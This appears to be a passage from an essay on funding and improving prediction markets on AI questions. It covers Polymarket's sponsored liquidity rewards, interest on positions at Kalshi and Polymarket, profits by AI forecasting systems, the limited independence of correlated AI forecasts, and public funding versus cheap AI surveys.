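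### What $70,000 did to one order book

Polymarket also lets outsiders add to the rewards on any market, as van Haaster describes in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*. On 17 February 2026, somebody added about $70,000 to the rewards on the contract on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. Telonex's *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market* compares the order book in the week before with the three days after.

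| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Median spread | None, already at the minimum of about 0.1 cents |
| Shares offered at the best prices | 23.5 times as many |
| Cost of raising the price by 1 cent | 7.8 times as high |
| Cost of lowering the price by 1 cent | 12.7 times as high |
| Accounts posting offers that were filled, per day | From 302 to 639 |
| Large trades after which the best offers were fully replaced within 30 seconds | From 27.3% to 49.9% |

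The order book deepened within minutes, so the rewards almost certainly caused the change. The timing also seems unplanned, since The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return* reports that the user contributed the money by accident. But the analysis covers only one famous contract over three days and comes from a company that sells market data. Nobody knows whether $70,000 would attract as many people to an obscure AI question.

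Yes shares cost about 3 to 4 cents at the time. The rewards had therefore made it about 13 times as expensive to lower a price that most traders considered too high. Telonex did not measure accuracy, and a single contract could not have shown it.

Evidence that such subsidies improve forecasts is still mostly theoretical. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) uses synthetic data to plan a study of professional trading firms, and predicts that they will lower trading costs more clearly than they will improve forecast accuracy.

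Paying for offers may also give a few firms a lot of influence over thin markets. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) covers 600 Polymarket markets. In the median market, trading was spread across the equivalent of 32 equally active accounts posting offers, but one to three accounts dominated some thin or niche markets. If a subsidy brings a single firm to an AI contract, the displayed probability may be little more than that firm's estimate.

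### Interest on long-dated positions

A larger *b* leaves the percentage return on a correction unchanged, so it can't make traders more willing to wait. Paying interest on positions directly addresses their reluctance to wait.

As of early December 2026, Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, including AI contracts, to users in the United States or its territories who keep an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only in markets it selects. The 13 eligible events it listed in March all concerned elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, not AI.

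The table applies these rates to a five-year contract with a true chance of 2%, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation.

| Interest on positions | Buying No pays above, if money earns 4% elsewhere | If it earns 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 39% |
| 3.5%, Kalshi's rate | 4.6% | 30% |
| 4%, Polymarket's rate in selected markets | 2.0% | 28% |

Kalshi's interest removes most of the distortion for a cautious saver, but much less of it for a professional trader with better uses for the money. Both platforms can change their rates at any time (Kalshi's was 4.05% when it launched the scheme), so someone who buys a contract on AI in 2035 has to guess what interest the platform will pay over the next nine years.

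The evidence for interest is also limited, since Maresca's simulation with AI traders didn't test markets that open at a bad price.

### What automated traders correct

Automated traders can check thousands of small markets that people ignore. The owner of CalibratedGhosts, an AI agent that trades on Manifold, attributes most of its success to niche markets, quick reactions to news and large numbers of small bets, including arbitrage between inconsistent prices. The agent has had more trouble finding good bets than estimating probabilities, and it eventually ran out of mana. It also follows rules, most of which it invented, that limit how far a single bet can move a price, so a market may stay partly mispriced even after the agent trades in it.

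AI forecasters have made much larger profits on real-money exchanges. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, the founder of the start-up Preseen reports that its system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, reported beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Preseen's system also came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, behind two humans, although one version had fallen to 40th partway through the summer contest. These were the successes people talked about at a conference, so they don't show how a typical trading program performs.

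The profits show that many Kalshi prices were wrong enough to exploit, but they probably didn't come from AI questions that resolve years away. Growing $35 into $2 million in seven months requires doubling the money about every two weeks, and a trader who can do that has no reason to lock it up until 2030. Automated traders may move into long-term questions as easy profits disappear. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that similar systems were competing for the rest.

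The cost of a forecast also determines which errors an automated trader will fix. FutureSearch's system charged $8 for a five-minute forecast that cited 212 sources. If an LMSR market opens at 50% and the forecast is 2%, correcting the price earns more than $8 on average once *b* exceeds about $13, which exposes the sponsor to a loss of about $9. To earn $8 on average by lowering the price from 5% to 2%, the trader would need a *b* of about $660 and a stake of about $600. Traders using cheap AI forecasts should therefore correct careless 50% prices long before they correct small errors in the price of a catastrophe.

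A sponsor could also buy the $8 forecast first and use it as the starting price. The subsidy would then pay only traders who disagreed with the forecast.

### Whether similar models add information

Ten AI traders add much less information than ten independent forecasters if they run on similar models and read the same web pages. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

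$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, ten systems are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 1.25. With a correlation of 0.2, ten are worth about 3.6.

Nobody has published that correlation for AI risk questions. Astral Codex Ten asked the FutureSearch and Preseen systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. For the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, they gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The forecasts could be similar because they were all right or because they shared the same mistakes, and it would take a large set of resolved questions to tell which.

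In a market with an automated market maker, a crowd of similar AI traders would still reduce the influence of the starting price, because they would bring more money and more tolerance for risk. But the price would then reflect their shared estimate. The market could have hundreds of traders, a narrow spread and a stable price, yet contain about as much information as a single forecast. If the traders also look up the current price before making their estimates, some of the error in the starting price could remain.

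### Public funding or a cheaper survey

*Building the truth machine* argues that prices on questions such as AI legislation are a public good. Anyone can read them for free, so no trader or sponsor captures their full value, and private funders will provide too few of them. It suggests that exchanges spend some of their sports betting income on liquidity in such markets. Philanthropic foundations and IARPA, a US intelligence research agency that has funded forecasting tournaments, could also contribute.

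Another hope in the essay is that businesses will trade to insure themselves against political decisions, which would give informed traders somebody to profit from. A commenter objects that a contract with a fixed payout is poor insurance, because a firm's losses depend on the size of a tax rise, not just on whether it happens. If the commenter is right, subsidies will have to keep funding the profits that informed traders would otherwise have made from those businesses.

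The public-good argument supports funding forecasts, but it doesn't show that they should come from a market, because a published survey is a public good too. Cost doesn't settle the choice between markets and other methods either. Hiring human superforecasters for a single question can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten. An LMSR market with *b* = $1,000 that opens at 50% costs its sponsor at most $693, plus running costs, and can respond to news until it closes. But taking the median forecast of five AI systems might cost $40, or $480 if repeated monthly for a year.

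*Building the truth machine* gives two reasons to keep markets even when AI forecasts are cheap. Prices show AI systems which questions deserve more work, and the chance of profit encourages people to reveal private information that no model can find online. The first reason is weak for a neglected market, because a price of 50% may only mean that nobody has examined the question. The second is stronger for some AI questions than for others. An engineer may know that a model will miss its release date, and a subsidy could make it worthwhile to trade on that knowledge, although the employer may forbid it. For a catastrophe in the 2040s, there may be no comparable private information, and a trader who had it would have to wait decades to be paid.
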